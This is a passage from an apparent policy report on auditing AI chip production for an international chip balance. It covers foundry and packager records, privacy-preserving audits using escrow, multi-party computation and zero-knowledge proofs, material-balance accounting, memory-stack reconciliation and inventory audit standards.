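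Cankaya addresses this objection in a footnote. He argues that the original record could be fraudulent only if someone had made unregistered chips before governments really wanted secret production, and had pressured TSMC without outsiders or potential whistleblowers noticing. He finds this scenario "somewhat contrived".

TSMC's records of older AI chips probably show the correct number made. In 2021, before the United States restricted sales of AI chips to China, hardly anyone had a reason to keep such chips out of TSMC's own files, and TSMC needed accurate files to improve its yields. Later smuggling gives little reason to doubt the count either, because smugglers can divert a chip after the factory has recorded it. The records may be wrong in other ways, though. For example, when Huawei ordered through a front company, TSMC's files could have had the correct number of dies but the wrong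 customer.

The answer is much weaker for future production. Once governments are negotiating a chip balance, they know that production figures will matter. A government that wants secret chips then has to plan only a few months ahead, roughly the time it takes to turn a wafer into finished packages. It could tell the foundry to leave certain lots out of the record before the next root. Whistleblowers would remain a risk, since many people in several firms would handle the chips. But Cankaya chose TSMC partly because neither the United States nor China controls it. That isn't true of SMIC, which the Chinese government could itself order to omit lots.

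Mailbox declarations have the same weakness, because an operator can simply not declare something. To catch undeclared enrichment, Boyer and colleagues added cameras and inspections at random times. The cameras would show whether the operator removed undeclared cylinders between the announcement of an inspection and the inspectors' arrival. If undeclared work is visible on *T* of the *T₀* days when it could take place, the chance that at least one of *r* inspections falls on such a day is:

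*1 − (1 − T/T₀)ʳ*

In one example, undeclared work takes 19 of 351 days, and an inspection agency needs 13 inspections to have a better than even chance of detecting it. Inspectors at a chip factory might do a similar calculation, but they would also have to recognise an unrecorded lot among thousands of recorded ones.

Commitments would still make this kind of cheating riskier. A government would have to decide which chips to hide while the factory was making them, before it knew where inspectors would look or what a defector might say. If an inspector found one of those chips in a data centre three years later, the foundry couldn't secretly add it to the old list.

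## Auditing the records without exposing trade secrets

A foundry that has committed to its records still has to let someone check them, but the records that could settle an accusation about hidden chips are also very valuable to competitors. TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix withheld customer details from the US Commerce Department in 2021, so they would probably resist an inspector who asked for wafer maps. A chip balance needs only the number of finished chips, though, so audits could reveal much less than the full records.

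### What each firm would lose

The main trade secrets that the records could expose are the foundry's yield and capacity. A rival could see how far ahead the foundry was, and a customer who knew that yields had improved could demand a lower price. Customers could also tell from its capacity figures how badly the foundry needed new orders.

Exposing the records would reveal the chip designer's production volumes and launch plans. Wafer lots for a new product move through the fab months before it goes on sale, so their histories would show that it was coming. Investors could use the volumes to predict revenue. If they saw that a designer had made 10,000 more packages than they expected, at $25,000 each, they could foresee an extra $250 million in sales.

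The memory maker's records would reveal information about its customers and the quality of its process. If Samsung saw how many HBM stacks SK hynix shipped to each customer, it could work out how much of Nvidia's business SK hynix had won. Test results would show how often stacks fail.

Firms in the supply chain also keep secrets from each other. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Semiconductor Testing* (Hasler, 2022), a project report from the University of Stuttgart, lists yield among the designer's secrets because it lets outsiders estimate production costs. Test results contain timestamps and equipment details, so a designer could use them to work out how busy a test house's machines are. The firm that makes the test machines wants to protect their settings and calibration data.

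Eli Roth of Teradyne, a test equipment maker, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Secure Data Sharing Becoming Critical For Chip Manufacturing* that firms guard data about devices, such as test results, most closely. Data about wafer processing come second, and data about machine health are probably the least protected. But an auditor needs test results to count good dies. Firms do share some of this data when it suits them. Foundries may give designers electrical measurements for each wafer, and the two sides typically agree in their contract how much to share.

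The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that a verification scheme can be reasonable for aggregate traffic patterns but impractical for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula. It made this argument when introducing *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report on how governments could verify five families of AI agreements. A country's yearly total of AI chips is fairly close in sensitivity to the traffic data, while a wafer map is much closer to the formula.

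### How little it takes to infer yield

Suppose a foundry tests 14,760 dies of 8 square centimetres each, which is about as large as AI processor dies get, and 9,840 of them pass. The yield is 66.7 per cent. A simple formula connects yield to the quality of the process:

*Y = exp(−A × D)*

Here *Y* is the yield, *A* is the area of the die and *D* is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. The formula assumes that defects land at random and that one is enough to ruin a die. Solving it for *D* gives:

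*D = −ln(0.667) ÷ 8 ≈ 0.05*

A competitor could then estimate the yield of any other product made on the same process:

| Die area | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| 1 cm² | 95% |
| 4 cm² | 82% |
| 8 cm² | 67% |

The competitor may be able to work out the foundry's yield without the test results. Anyone can open a chip, measure the die and calculate that about 60 fit on a wafer. If an audit published that the foundry had finished 246 wafers and the packager had turned them into 4,680 two-die packages, the competitor could calculate that 9,360 of about 14,760 dies, or 63.4 per cent, had made it through both fabrication and packaging. Packaging usually succeeds 95 to 99 per cent of the time, which would put the foundry's yield between 64 and 67 per cent. An auditor who wants to protect the yield should therefore avoid publishing the wafer and package counts together.

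The estimate of 0.05 defects per square centimetre is rough, mainly because designers sell dies with parts disabled. If 3,000 of the 9,840 dies that passed had a defect in a part that the designer switched off, only 6,840 were flawless, or 46.3 per cent of all the dies. The formula then gives about 0.10 defects per square centimetre, twice the first estimate. Defects also tend to cluster, and a die with several defects counts as only one failure, so the formula can understate how many there are. But even a rough estimate would help a competitor, who could use the detailed bin codes to correct for the disabled parts.

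The auditor has good reason to want the yield too, because hiding it from everyone would make it easier for the foundry to under-report its good dies. If the foundry claimed that only 60 per cent of those dies had passed, it could hide 984 good ones, enough for 492 packages.

### Reading the records on site

The technically simplest audit is to let inspectors read the records at the factory and take nothing away. They might sit at a terminal in a closed room, choose a lot, and have an employee call up its history and test results. They would leave their phones outside, because an engineer stole TSMC's 2-nanometre secrets by photographing screens. They could leave their notes in a sealed cabinet at the plant until the next visit.

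The inspectors would learn whatever they asked to see. They couldn't memorise the results for 14,760 dies, so wafer maps would be fairly safe, but they could easily remember the two numbers that give the yield. The foundry would have to trust each inspector not to reveal what they saw, and the inspectors would have to trust that the terminal showed the real database.

Nuclear inspectors already work under rules of this kind. The standard safeguards agreement requires the IAEA to ask for only the minimum information it needs and to protect commercial secrets. If a government considers some design information particularly sensitive, the agency must be prepared to examine it on the government's premises, provided inspectors can return to it later. Under the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, a government can use "managed access" to restrict what they see and protect proprietary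 information, as long as they can still do their job.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent because most of the plants it covers are privately owned. For one class of chemicals, it gives inspectors access to records, where appropriate, to check that production matches what was declared. Its confidentiality annex requires them to work as unintrusively as possible and to report only facts relevant to compliance. Staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the inspections, sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it.

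Under the annex, the organisation also isn't liable if its staff break those agreements. Chip designers might find that hard to accept, since a leaked launch plan could cost them far more than they could recover from an individual inspector. A chip treaty might need a compensation fund to get the designers' cooperation.

Governments would also worry about spying. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. Those reports would presumably make China wary of letting American inspectors use a terminal in an SMIC fab.

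Still, on-site access has the best track record of the options. The two inspectorates have done thousands of inspections under these rules, although neither seems to have had to trace close to a million individually numbered products a year.

### A neutral auditor who reports only totals

Governments could also appoint a neutral auditor to examine the records instead of sending their own inspectors. The auditor would see as much as an on-site inspector but tell governments only the total number of chips and whether the records supported it. Accounting firms do something similar when they check a company's stock and sales, then sign accounts that contain much less detail.

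In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) recommend "neutral third-party verification authorities" and ways of sharing data that preserve privacy, because the industry is so opaque. Their Oxford paper is about whether someone has tampered with a chip during design or manufacturing, not how many chips a factory made. They find that no single technique protects well enough against tampering, so they want several layers of checks, with the strictest for the chips where an attack would do the most harm.

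The recommendation would also work reasonably well for counting chips. A neutral authority that already had access to production lots and test data to check for tampering could count packages at little extra cost. AI chips would presumably be among the critical chips that get the strictest checks. But the authority could check for tampering by sampling chips, while a production count has to include all of them.

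Even a total can reveal trade secrets. If the auditor reports that a country made 1,000,000 AI packages in a year, a designer that ordered 800,000 of them can work out that its competitors ordered the other 200,000. If it has only one competitor, it learns that firm's exact volume. Monthly totals make this worse because a sudden rise may coincide with a known product launch.

The auditor can limit the harm from disclosure by reporting once a year, some months late, and rounding the figure. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets governments declare the production of some widely used chemicals in ranges, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. A range that wide would be useless in a chip balance, but rounding a yearly total to the nearest thousand packages adds an error of at most 500, which is small beside the thousands of chips in a serious violation. Rounding each monthly total instead could add an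 error of as much as 6,000 over the year.

The hard part is finding an auditor everyone trusts. The United States and China would both suspect it of working for the other, and its archive would attract hackers. Chaki, Schallhart and Veith, in *Verification Across Intellectual Property Boundaries*, propose replacing the auditor with a computer that both sides control. They designed it for software suppliers whose customers want to verify the code without seeing it. The customer decides which checks the computer runs, and the supplier controls what the computer communicates so that it can't leak the code.

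At a foundry, the inspectors would supply the program that counts the packages, and the foundry would release only the total. Both sides would have to inspect the program beforehand, because it could be written to leak the yield by encoding it in the last few digits of the total. They would also need to trust the computer's hardware, which is a problem because its chips come from the kind of factory being audited.

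*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) suggests a similar division for AI data centres. Devices on the cables record hashes of all data going in and out. An auditor can later demand the data behind a hash, but the data centre sends it to a separate facility that protects its privacy.

Chip firms already let third parties handle some of their factory data when they expect better yields in return. Semiconductor Engineering names three commercial platforms for sharing manufacturing data: one from PDF Solutions, one from NI, and Athinia, a partnership between Merck and Palantir. An arms inspection would not offer firms that benefit, and none of these platforms is known to have been used to count AI chips for a government.

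### Opening sealed entries a few at a time

The firm could also seal all its records at the start and open them gradually. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, designed such a scheme for North Korea. The United States wanted a full list of North Korea's nuclear sites, but North Korea feared that the list would be used for targeting if talks collapsed. Under the scheme, North Korea would put the whole list into a Merkle tree and hand over only the root, a number short enough to write on a piece of paper. It would then reveal one site at a time as negotiations progressed, and inspectors would visit each site to check the entry.

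The tree has a place for each of the 151,200 points on a grid over North Korea, though the team expected only 100 to 200 sites. The other places contain a sealed statement that nothing is there. If American satellites spotted something suspicious, the United States could give the coordinates, and North Korea would have to prove whether it had declared a site at that point, without revealing anything about the others.

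A chip registry could use possible ECIDs in place of map coordinates. When inspectors found a chip in an unregistered data centre, they would send its ECID to the foundry, which would have to prove that the ECID was in the records or that its place was empty. The numbering scheme in the earlier example allows about 91 billion dies, too many to store an entry for each, but Philippe and colleagues note that other cryptographic structures can provide the same proofs without storing the empty places.

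Each entry can also have layers. In their design, the first layer of an entry describes the site and includes the hash of a second layer with more sensitive data, such as the number of warheads. It also contains a random number from the inspectors, which proves that North Korea sealed the entry after receiving that number. For a package of AI chips, the layers might look like this:

| Layer | Contents | When the firm opens it |
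|---|---|---|
| 1 | Package code, type of chip, month of final test | Inspectors choose the entry |
| 2 | ECIDs of the dies, serial numbers of the HBM stacks | Inspectors have the chip in front of them |
| 3 | Wafer-test results, bins, machine history | Only in a dispute |

Inspectors wouldn't need to open many entries to find widespread errors. If 1 per cent of the entries were false in a way that an inspection would reveal, the chance of catching at least one in a random sample of 300 would be:

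*1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%*

The choice of sample affects which trade secrets the inspectors learn. If they opened 300 random entries for tested dies, they would expect to find about 200 passes, and the actual count would reveal the yield to within about 5 percentage points. A sample of 300 packages that passed final test would not reveal the yield, provided that the third layer stayed closed.

Opened entries can also reveal information about sealed ones. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes a "passport" for each warhead, a chain of sealed entries about its movements and maintenance. In one example, a country opens a few fields of one entry, and the other side deduces where the warhead was at the previous entry because the operation wasn't a transport. Similarly, two opened packages with dies from the same lot would suggest when the foundry processed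 the rest of that lot.

Inspectors using an escrow have to trust the hash function, but no one has to trust a neutral auditor. The inspectors also have to be able to choose entries at random, since a firm that picked its own would start with the harmless ones. Philippe and colleagues point out that North Korea might well prefer to choose the order in which entries are opened. They say that an escrow could include production records, but no government appears to have used one. An escrow also gives no production total until the firm has opened every entry, so inspectors who wanted one sooner would need a way to add up the sealed entries.

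### Adding up numbers that nobody shares

Firms can calculate a total together without showing anyone their own figures. The method is called multi-party computation, and for a sum it takes only simple arithmetic. Suppose three packagers made 520,000, 310,000 and 170,000 packages. Each one splits its figure into two random-looking numbers and sends them to two different servers. The numbers work like a car's odometer that goes back to zero after 9,999,999:

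| | Packages made | Sent to server 1 | Sent to server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packager A | 520,000 | 7,314,208 | 3,205,792 |
| Packager B | 310,000 | 2,950,117 | 7,359,883 |
| Packager C | 170,000 | 8,046,551 | 2,123,449 |
| Sum | 1,000,000 | 8,310,876 | 2,689,124 |

Packager A's two numbers add up to 10,520,000, which the odometer would show as 520,000. Each server adds up the numbers it received and publishes only the sum, and the two sums together come to 1,000,000. Neither server can work out any packager's figure on its own, because each number it received is consistent with any figure.

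The largest packager can still subtract its own output from the total to learn what the others made between them. The packagers also have to trust that the servers don't secretly share data with each other. In the system that Hasler built, the inputs stay private as long as at least one server is honest, and an honest server will detect tampering by another and stop. If the United States, China and Taiwan each ran a server, each would have to trust only its own.

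Hasler tested the system on real data from a chip production line, supplied by the test-equipment maker Advantest. In one trial, the servers counted how many measurements fell outside the designer's limits without seeing the measurements or the limits. His program adds a hidden 1 or 0 to the count for every measurement. An ordinary program would add 1 only when a measurement failed, and so reveal which ones had failed.

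The count took 10 milliseconds per sample, after 389 milliseconds of preparation and 20.3 megabytes of network traffic. A sample seems to mean all the measurements for one wafer or die. At one sample per die, the 14,760 dies in the yield example would need about an hour and a half of preparation, two and a half minutes for the count, and 300 gigabytes of traffic. A million dies would take four and a half days to prepare on one pair of machines, though Hasler ran 83 copies in parallel without losing speed. Network traffic made up about 98 per cent of the cloud bill, and in 2022 he was working on a version that would need much less.

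Comparisons cause most of this overhead, because servers have to exchange data for each one, while additions cause almost none. Totaling the packages that firms say passed would therefore add little overhead. Judging every die again from its measurements would add much more, but would still be feasible.

People have used multi-party computation for real decisions. In 2008, about 1,200 Danish farmers traded contracts to grow sugar beet without revealing their bids. In Boston, more than 100 employers have used it to calculate the pay gap between men and women without showing anyone their payrolls. These calculations were about as complex as a production total, but the participants had much less reason to lie. If packager C entered 150,000 instead of 170,000, the servers would add the figures correctly, but the total would be 20,000 too low. To prevent this, the auditor has to tie each figure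 to records the firm has already sealed.

### Proving a total from hidden entries

A zero-knowledge proof can make that connection. It is a short file that lets the reader check that a statement about hidden data is true without seeing the data. Here, it would show that the sealed entries published during the year add up to the declared total.

One way to do this is to seal the numbers so that anyone can add them while they are still hidden. The firm seals a count *n* as:

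*C = gⁿ × hʳ*

Here *g* and *h* are fixed public values, *r* is a secret random number, and the firm does the calculation in a number system where nobody knows how to work backwards to *n*. Multiplying two sealed counts adds the numbers inside them:

*(gⁿ¹ × hʳ¹) × (gⁿ² × hʳ²) = gⁿ¹⁺ⁿ² × hʳ¹⁺ʳ²*

Suppose three lots yield 480, 500 and 510 packages. The packager publishes a sealed count for each lot and later declares the total, 1,490, along with the sum of the three random numbers. The auditor multiplies the sealed counts and checks the result against the declared total, without learning the count for any lot.

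A packager could cheat by sealing a negative number. If it had made 60,000 packages, it could add a fake lot of −10,000 and prove that it had made 50,000. Each sealed count therefore needs a second proof that it lies in a sensible range, such as 0 to 1,500. The cryptocurrency Monero uses the same combination to hide transaction amounts while letting anyone check that nobody has created coins out of nothing. Monero processes thousands of transactions a day, so the method works at the scale of a packager's output, but it has not yet been shown to work for anything like an arms treaty.

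Ordinary hashes can't be added this way, so a firm that had sealed its records in a Merkle tree would need a more general kind of proof. Perry and Zhukov built one for their warhead passports. Each time a warhead moves or goes in for maintenance, its owner proves that the new entry follows the treaty's rules, for example that the journey took a reasonable time. In their tests, each proof took about 37 minutes to prepare on a rented cloud machine. It was 384 bytes long, and the other side could check it in about 23 milliseconds.

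If a packager needed a similar proof for each of a million packages a year, the proofs would take about 71 years of computing, or 71 such machines running all year. Renting those machines would cost almost nothing compared with the value of the packages, which at $25,000 each are worth $25 billion. *Verifiable Manufacturing Using Blockchain* (2023) calls the cost of a proof for every manufactured item prohibitive, which may be true for cheap goods but not for these packages. The packager could also prove claims about whole lots instead of single packages.

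Much of the computing time in Perry and Zhukov's system comes from using an American and a Russian hash function together, because neither country trusts the other's. The result is secure if either function is. Hash functions designed for this kind of proof need less than a hundredth as many calculation steps. A chip treaty could face the same choice, since China has its own standard hash function, SM3.

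The two sides would also have to set up the proof system together. The type that Perry and Zhukov use needs public values generated in advance, and anyone who kept the secrets used to generate them could forge proofs. If both governments contribute to the values, a forger would need the secrets of both.

These proofs could have similar uses in business. *Confidentiality-Preserving Verifiable Business Processes through Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) considers a carmaker that must check a supplier's emissions figures but today can't without seeing the supplier's sensitive business data. A packager's declaration similarly depends on the memory maker's figures. In chip design, *BlindMarket* (2026) describes a system that lets a buyer privately verify a ready-made block of circuitry before buying it, without a trusted third party. Neither paper involves counting physical chips.

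The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies showed a prototype of the warhead system to the US State Department in 2023, but no treaty uses it. Its designers assume the entries are accurate because the American and Russian militaries need correct inventories for their own safety. A similar argument is that a foundry needs correct records to manage its yield. The designers still expect on-site inspections to accompany the system.

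For some agreements, the firm could keep even the total secret. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists fab inspections to check that a plant makes no more than a set number of chips. If the limit were 1,000,000, the firm could use the same range proof that rules out negative lots to prove that 1,000,000 minus its hidden total wasn't negative. Governments that wanted a chip balance would still need the total.

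## Turning the records into a production figure

An inspector at a terminal, a neutral auditor and a cryptographic program would all use the same arithmetic to turn the records into a number of chips. One rule applies at every stage of production:

*opening stock + receipts = output + losses + closing stock*

Everything a stage held at the start of the period or received during it must have moved on, failed or stayed there. Each stage's output should also match what the next stage received, even when the two stages belong to different firms.

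### From 250 wafers to 4,560 chips

Suppose a foundry starts ten lots of an AI processor, 250 wafers in all, and scraps four wafers along the way. The other 246 wafers have 60 die positions each, which makes 14,760 dies, and 9,840 of these pass wafer test. The packager puts two good dies in each package. It starts 4,800 packages, which takes 9,600 dies, and keeps the remaining 240 dies in stock. Assembly ruins 144 packages and another 96 fail the final test, so the packager finishes 4,560 packages.

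| Stage | Unit | Opening stock | Receipts | Output | Losses | Closing stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Wafers | 0 | 250 | 246 | 4 | 0 |
| Wafer test | Dies | 0 | 14,760 | 9,840 | 4,920 | 0 |
| Store of good dies | Dies | 0 | 9,840 | 9,600 | 0 | 240 |
| Assembly | Packages | 0 | 4,800 | 4,656 | 144 | 0 |
| Final test | Packages | 0 | 4,656 | 4,560 | 96 | 0 |

The auditor can check the whole chain by accounting for every good die. The finished packages contain 9,120 dies, the ruined packages contain 480, and 240 are in the store, for a total of 9,840.

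A real factory always has wafers in process, unlike the invented one, which starts and ends the period with almost none. If wafers take three months to finish and the foundry starts 250 a month, about 750 are in process at any time, and the wafers it finishes in June are ones it started in March. If the foundry is expanding, it finishes fewer wafers in June than it starts, so some would seem to be missing to an auditor who compared the two figures. Counting the wafers in process at the start and end of the period accounts for the difference.

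Totals can also agree by accident. If the packager counted 30 dies twice and lost track of 30 others, the mistakes would cancel out. Comparing the records die by die would reveal both. The E142 standard, which covers wafer maps and packaging records, makes this possible in principle. Huntley's *Traceability and Security across the Supply Chain* explains that a firm can use it to link the parts list of each item it ships to the items it received from its suppliers. But SEMI put off a separate standard for recording custody between firms until it had built more consensus, so handovers between firms are harder to trace.

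The losses column needs care because every entry removes chips from the account. The IAEA's Safeguards Glossary distinguishes material that an operator has measured and disposed of, so that nobody can use it again, from waste that the operator still stores. Stored waste leaves the ordinary inventory but remains under safeguards. An auditor could similarly count the 240 ruined packages as production losses but keep them on a separate list until someone shreds them, because some of their dies or memory stacks might still work.

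### Which event to count

An auditor could count an AI chip at several points in production, and the example gives a different number at each:

| Counting point | Count in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Die passes wafer test | 9,840 dies, enough for 4,920 packages | Includes dies that never become chips |
| Package assembled | 4,656 | Includes packages that fail final test |
| Package passes final test | 4,560 | Leaves out packages waiting for the test |
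| Unit shipped | 4,200, if 360 are still in the warehouse | Leaves out unsold chips |

The best time to count a chip in a chip balance is when its package passes the final test. This is the first point at which a working AI chip is known to exist, and few chips should fail between then and shipment. The package also has its own code by then, and the test date shows which period to count it in.

In the example, counting good dies would overstate production by 7.9 per cent. If a country had made a million packages, inspectors would look for 79,000 chips that never existed.

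Counting at shipment would leave out chips that a designer can't or won't sell yet. Besides the 700,000 unsold H200s mentioned earlier, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia was left with 600,000 to 700,000 H20s, a chip it made for China, when the United States restricted their export in April 2025. AMD had the same problem with its MI308X, but sold some late that year after it got export licences. A count of shipments would have put those chips in the quarter when the licences arrived, months after AMD made them.

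Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips, is unusual in disclosing both how many units it produces and how many it sells. According to Epoch AI, its annual report for 2025 gives 127,673 units produced and 117,436 sold across all products, so a count of sales would have missed about 10,000 of the units made that year. For 2024, a count of sales would have overstated production. Working back from the growth rates in the report, Epoch gets about 25,000 units produced and 38,900 sold that year. Epoch attributes the extra sales to small, cheap chips for use outside data centres. Whatever their type, at least 13,900 of the chips sold in 2024 presumably came from stock made in earlier years.

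Shipping records also make it easy to count the same package more than once. A package may go from the packager to a server factory, then to a distributor and then to a customer, with a new record each time.

Every country in a balance should count chips at the same point in production. If they all counted packaged chips, and a packager in Malaysia assembled dies from a foundry in Taiwan, Malaysia would report the production and Taiwan would report none, though Taiwan could still declare the dies as component exports. If Taiwan counted dies as chips and Malaysia counted packages, the world total would include the same chips twice.

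The auditor would also need rules for unusual cases. A package that fails in June and passes a retest in July should count once, in July. An engineering sample should count if it passes. A chip that comes back for repair should keep its original entry. Listing each package code once, with the date of its first pass, covers all three cases.

Inspectors would still need to watch the earlier stages, and the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) starts monitoring at fabrication. It leaves the definition of an AI chip to an annex, which would be a sensible place to set the point at which chips are counted. The treaty also allows a cap on the number of AI chips made each year. A packager close to its cap could leave assembled packages untested until January so that they count toward the next year, so it should have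 to report how many untested packages it holds.

### Memory as a second count

The 4,560 comes from the foundry's and the packager's records, which may belong to the same company. The memory maker's deliveries allow a check against a different firm. Each package in the example takes eight HBM stacks, so 4,800 packages used 38,400 stacks. Another 600 are still in the packager's store. The packager should therefore have received 39,000 stacks, but the memory maker reports delivering 39,160:

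*39,160 − 38,400 − 600 = 160*

The 160 missing stacks would fill 20 packages, or about 0.4 per cent of output.

How worrying that is depends on what is missing. Nuclear plants that handle powder or gas expect a small gap because their measurements aren't exact. The IAEA's expected uncertainty is 0.2 per cent for uranium enrichment and 1 per cent for plutonium reprocessing, so a 0.4 per cent gap wouldn't stand out much. But where a plant handles separate, countable items, the IAEA says the gap should be zero, and inspectors should investigate any other result as a sign of a problem, such as an accounting mistake. HBM stacks are countable, so the auditor should look for all 160.

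The packager's receiving log is the place to start. If it lists 39,000 stacks, the two firms disagree about what the packager received. If it lists 39,160, the stacks went missing inside the packager's plant, at least on paper. The auditor can then look for the record that would confirm or rule out each explanation:

| Possible explanation | Innocent or suspicious | Record that would decide |
|---|---|---|
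| The stacks were in transit at the end of the period | Innocent | Carrier's waybill and the packager's receipts for the following days |
| The packager returned faulty stacks | Innocent | Return papers and the memory maker's credit notes |
| Technicians used up stacks while setting up machines | Innocent | Engineering and scrap logs |
| The memory maker scanned some trays twice | Innocent | List of serial numbers, in which each should appear once |
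| The packager built 20 packages off the books | Suspicious | Machine logs and the use of dies, interposers and substrates |
| Someone took loose stacks from the store | Suspicious | Physical recount and access records |
| The memory maker sent the stacks to someone else | Suspicious | Waybills, payments and the packager's signed receipts |

The die account makes secret packages less likely. Twenty secret packages would need 40 good dies, and the records account for all 9,840 good dies. The packager would have had to get dies from elsewhere, or someone would have had to record 40 good dies as failures. With 4,920 failed dies in the records, 40 would be easy to overlook, so the auditor should still check the machine logs.

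Comparing the two firms' lists of serial numbers would narrow the search further. If the memory maker lists 39,160 stacks and the packager lists 39,000, inspectors would know which 160 stacks to look for later. This comparison wouldn't be possible if the packager recorded its memory only by lot.

The carrier's shipping documents are useful because they come from a third firm. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, recommend comparing waybills and tracking data with warehouses' receiving reports and inventory logs. But they rate document checks on chip exports as low in effectiveness, because people can forge documents and hide behind obscure company structures. They think such checks would probably work only against violators of low to moderate sophistication.

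Records from the next few periods would also help. If the stacks were in transit, they will show up in the packager's next receipts and the gap will close, unless a similar number is in transit again. The auditor can therefore add up the gaps from successive periods, as the IAEA does with nuclear material. Shipments in transit would keep the sum near 0 or 160. If 160 stacks disappeared every month, the sum would reach 1,920 after a year, enough for 240 packages.

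Until someone explains the gap, the auditor should keep the production figure at 4,560 and report the unexplained memory, enough for 20 packages, separately. Adding 20 to the figure would treat one of seven explanations as proven.

### How accountants audit stock

Accountants have long had to check whether companies have the goods they claim, and many of their methods would work for chips. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing listed companies. Its inventory standard, *AS 2510*, calls for auditors to watch the company count its stock, or to satisfy themselves that its other methods are about as reliable as a full count. Auditors who have done neither can't rely on tests of the accounting records alone. They must also make or observe some physical counts and test the transactions in between. Checking a chip factory's databases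 alone would therefore not meet the US standard for auditing ordinary inventory.

The transactions matter because the count rarely happens at the exact end of the period. Say the auditor counts 610 memory stacks in the packager's store on 3 July. The log shows that 130 arrived and 120 left since the end of June. The store must have held 600 at the end of June:

*610 − 130 + 120 = 600*

The publisher Dummies advises auditors to have manufacturers stop production and leave goods in place during an inventory count. A fab runs day and night, and stopping it would be very expensive. The PCAOB's standard, *AS 2510*, allows alternatives. If a company keeps good running records and regularly checks them against physical counts, the auditor can usually observe those counts during the year or after it ends. The company may also count only a sample if its method is statistically sound. The PCAOB is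 considering changes to the standard.

Nuclear regulators count material for similar reasons. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a physical inventory confirms that the accounting records are reliable and can reveal unmeasured losses. Nuclear inspectors sometimes visit two plants at the same time so that operators can't move material from one to the other and have it counted twice. Packagers that hold the same product would need simultaneous inspections too. Inspectors would also have to check that the goods are real. Avellar and Grunewald recount prosecutors' allegations that men linked to the server maker Super Micro staged dummy servers for an inspection.

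Auditors also ask outsiders to confirm what a company tells them. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2310*, the auditor chooses which items to confirm and exchanges the requests and answers directly with the other firm, so that the company under audit can't change them. According to the standard, a blank form may give better evidence than one that already contains the figure. In the memory example, the auditor should ask the memory maker how many stacks it delivered, without mentioning the packager's 39,000. The auditor also has to consider whether the other firm has a reason to give a wrong answer. A memory maker that sells most of its HBM to one designer might not want to contradict that designer's packager.

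*AS 2510* ordinarily requires an auditor to get written confirmation of goods in outside warehouses from whoever holds them. If the goods are a large share of the company's assets, the auditor must do more, such as observing a count there. AI chips often need such checks because dies and memory that belong to a designer may spend weeks at a packager.

Cut-off tests check that both sides of a transaction record it in the same period. The auditor takes shipments from the last days of one period and the first days of the next and compares their dates in both firms' books. According to CPA Exams Mastery's *Auditing Inventory Observation, Existence, and Costing*, whether goods in transit belong in the count depends on the shipping terms, which can vary by contract. A chip balance would work better with one rule for everyone, such as counting goods in the sender's stock until the receiver scans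 them.

Mismatched reporting years could cause far bigger errors than goods in transit. Nvidia's financial year ends in late January, nearly four weeks after the calendar year. An auditor who combined Nvidia's financial year with another firm's calendar year could be off by nearly four weeks of production, or about 77,000 packages for a packager that makes a million a year.

*AS 2510* also helps with the opening stock, which nobody will have counted before the first balance. An auditor who is satisfied with the current stock can work back to the earlier stock by testing past transactions and reviewing records of earlier counts. The standard mentions gross profit tests too, which infer stock from sales and the usual profit margin, but these would be less useful because they rely on the same kind of assumption that makes outside estimates uncertain.

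### Why a clean audit is not enough

The audit opinion on a listed Chinese chip company's accounts probably doesn't cover its production volumes, though a government might argue that the audited accounts mean the company's chip stocks have already been audited. Cambricon's *2025年年度报告* (2026), its annual report, states that the auditor Pan-China gave its accounts a clean opinion. That opinion covers the financial statements, but Chinese annual reports normally put production volumes in management's discussion of the business, so it probably doesn't cover the 127,673 units.

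Financial auditors test quantities mainly to check a monetary value. According to a study from the AICPA, the American institute of accountants, an inventory audit has to establish that the goods exist and belong to the company, that the list of them is complete, that their value and condition are right, and that the accounts present them properly. The final opinion only has to rule out errors large enough to matter to investors. In January 2026, Nvidia's accounts showed $21.4 billion of inventory, valued at cost. Epoch AI estimates that an H200 costs $3,480 to make, so 10,000 of them would make up $34.8 million, or about 0.16 per cent, of that total. An auditor could miss all 10,000 and still be right to give Nvidia a clean opinion.

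Auditors also tend to worry more about stock that a company claims but doesn't have, because claiming it makes profits look higher. A country that wants to hide chips would instead leave real ones out of its records.

The recorded value of a chip inventory can fall without any change in the number of chips. When the United States restricted exports of the H20, Nvidia wrote down its H20 inventory by $1.9 billion, which was much of its value. A chip balance should still count all of the 600,000 or more chips in that inventory.

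Counting chips by owner can mislead in the same way. Epoch couldn't use Google's or Amazon's inventory figures because outside partners handle manufacturing for both companies, and finished chips don't appear on Google's or Amazon's balance sheets before shipment. A chip balance should therefore list chips by location, regardless of who owns them.

### Errors that records remove, and errors that stay

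A count would remove many of the assumptions that outsiders have to make. Suppose an outsider somehow knew that the foundry in the example had finished exactly 246 wafers, but had to use Epoch's general ranges for yield, 50 to 85 per cent for dies and 95 to 99 per cent for mature packaging. The lowest and highest results would be:

*14,760 × 0.50 × 0.95 ÷ 2 ≈ 3,500*

*14,760 × 0.85 × 0.99 ÷ 2 ≈ 6,200*

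The auditor wouldn't need a range, because the records list 9,840 good dies and 4,560 finished packages. Epoch starts from revenue for most designers, though, and needs yields mainly to estimate costs and to compare its figures with factory supply.

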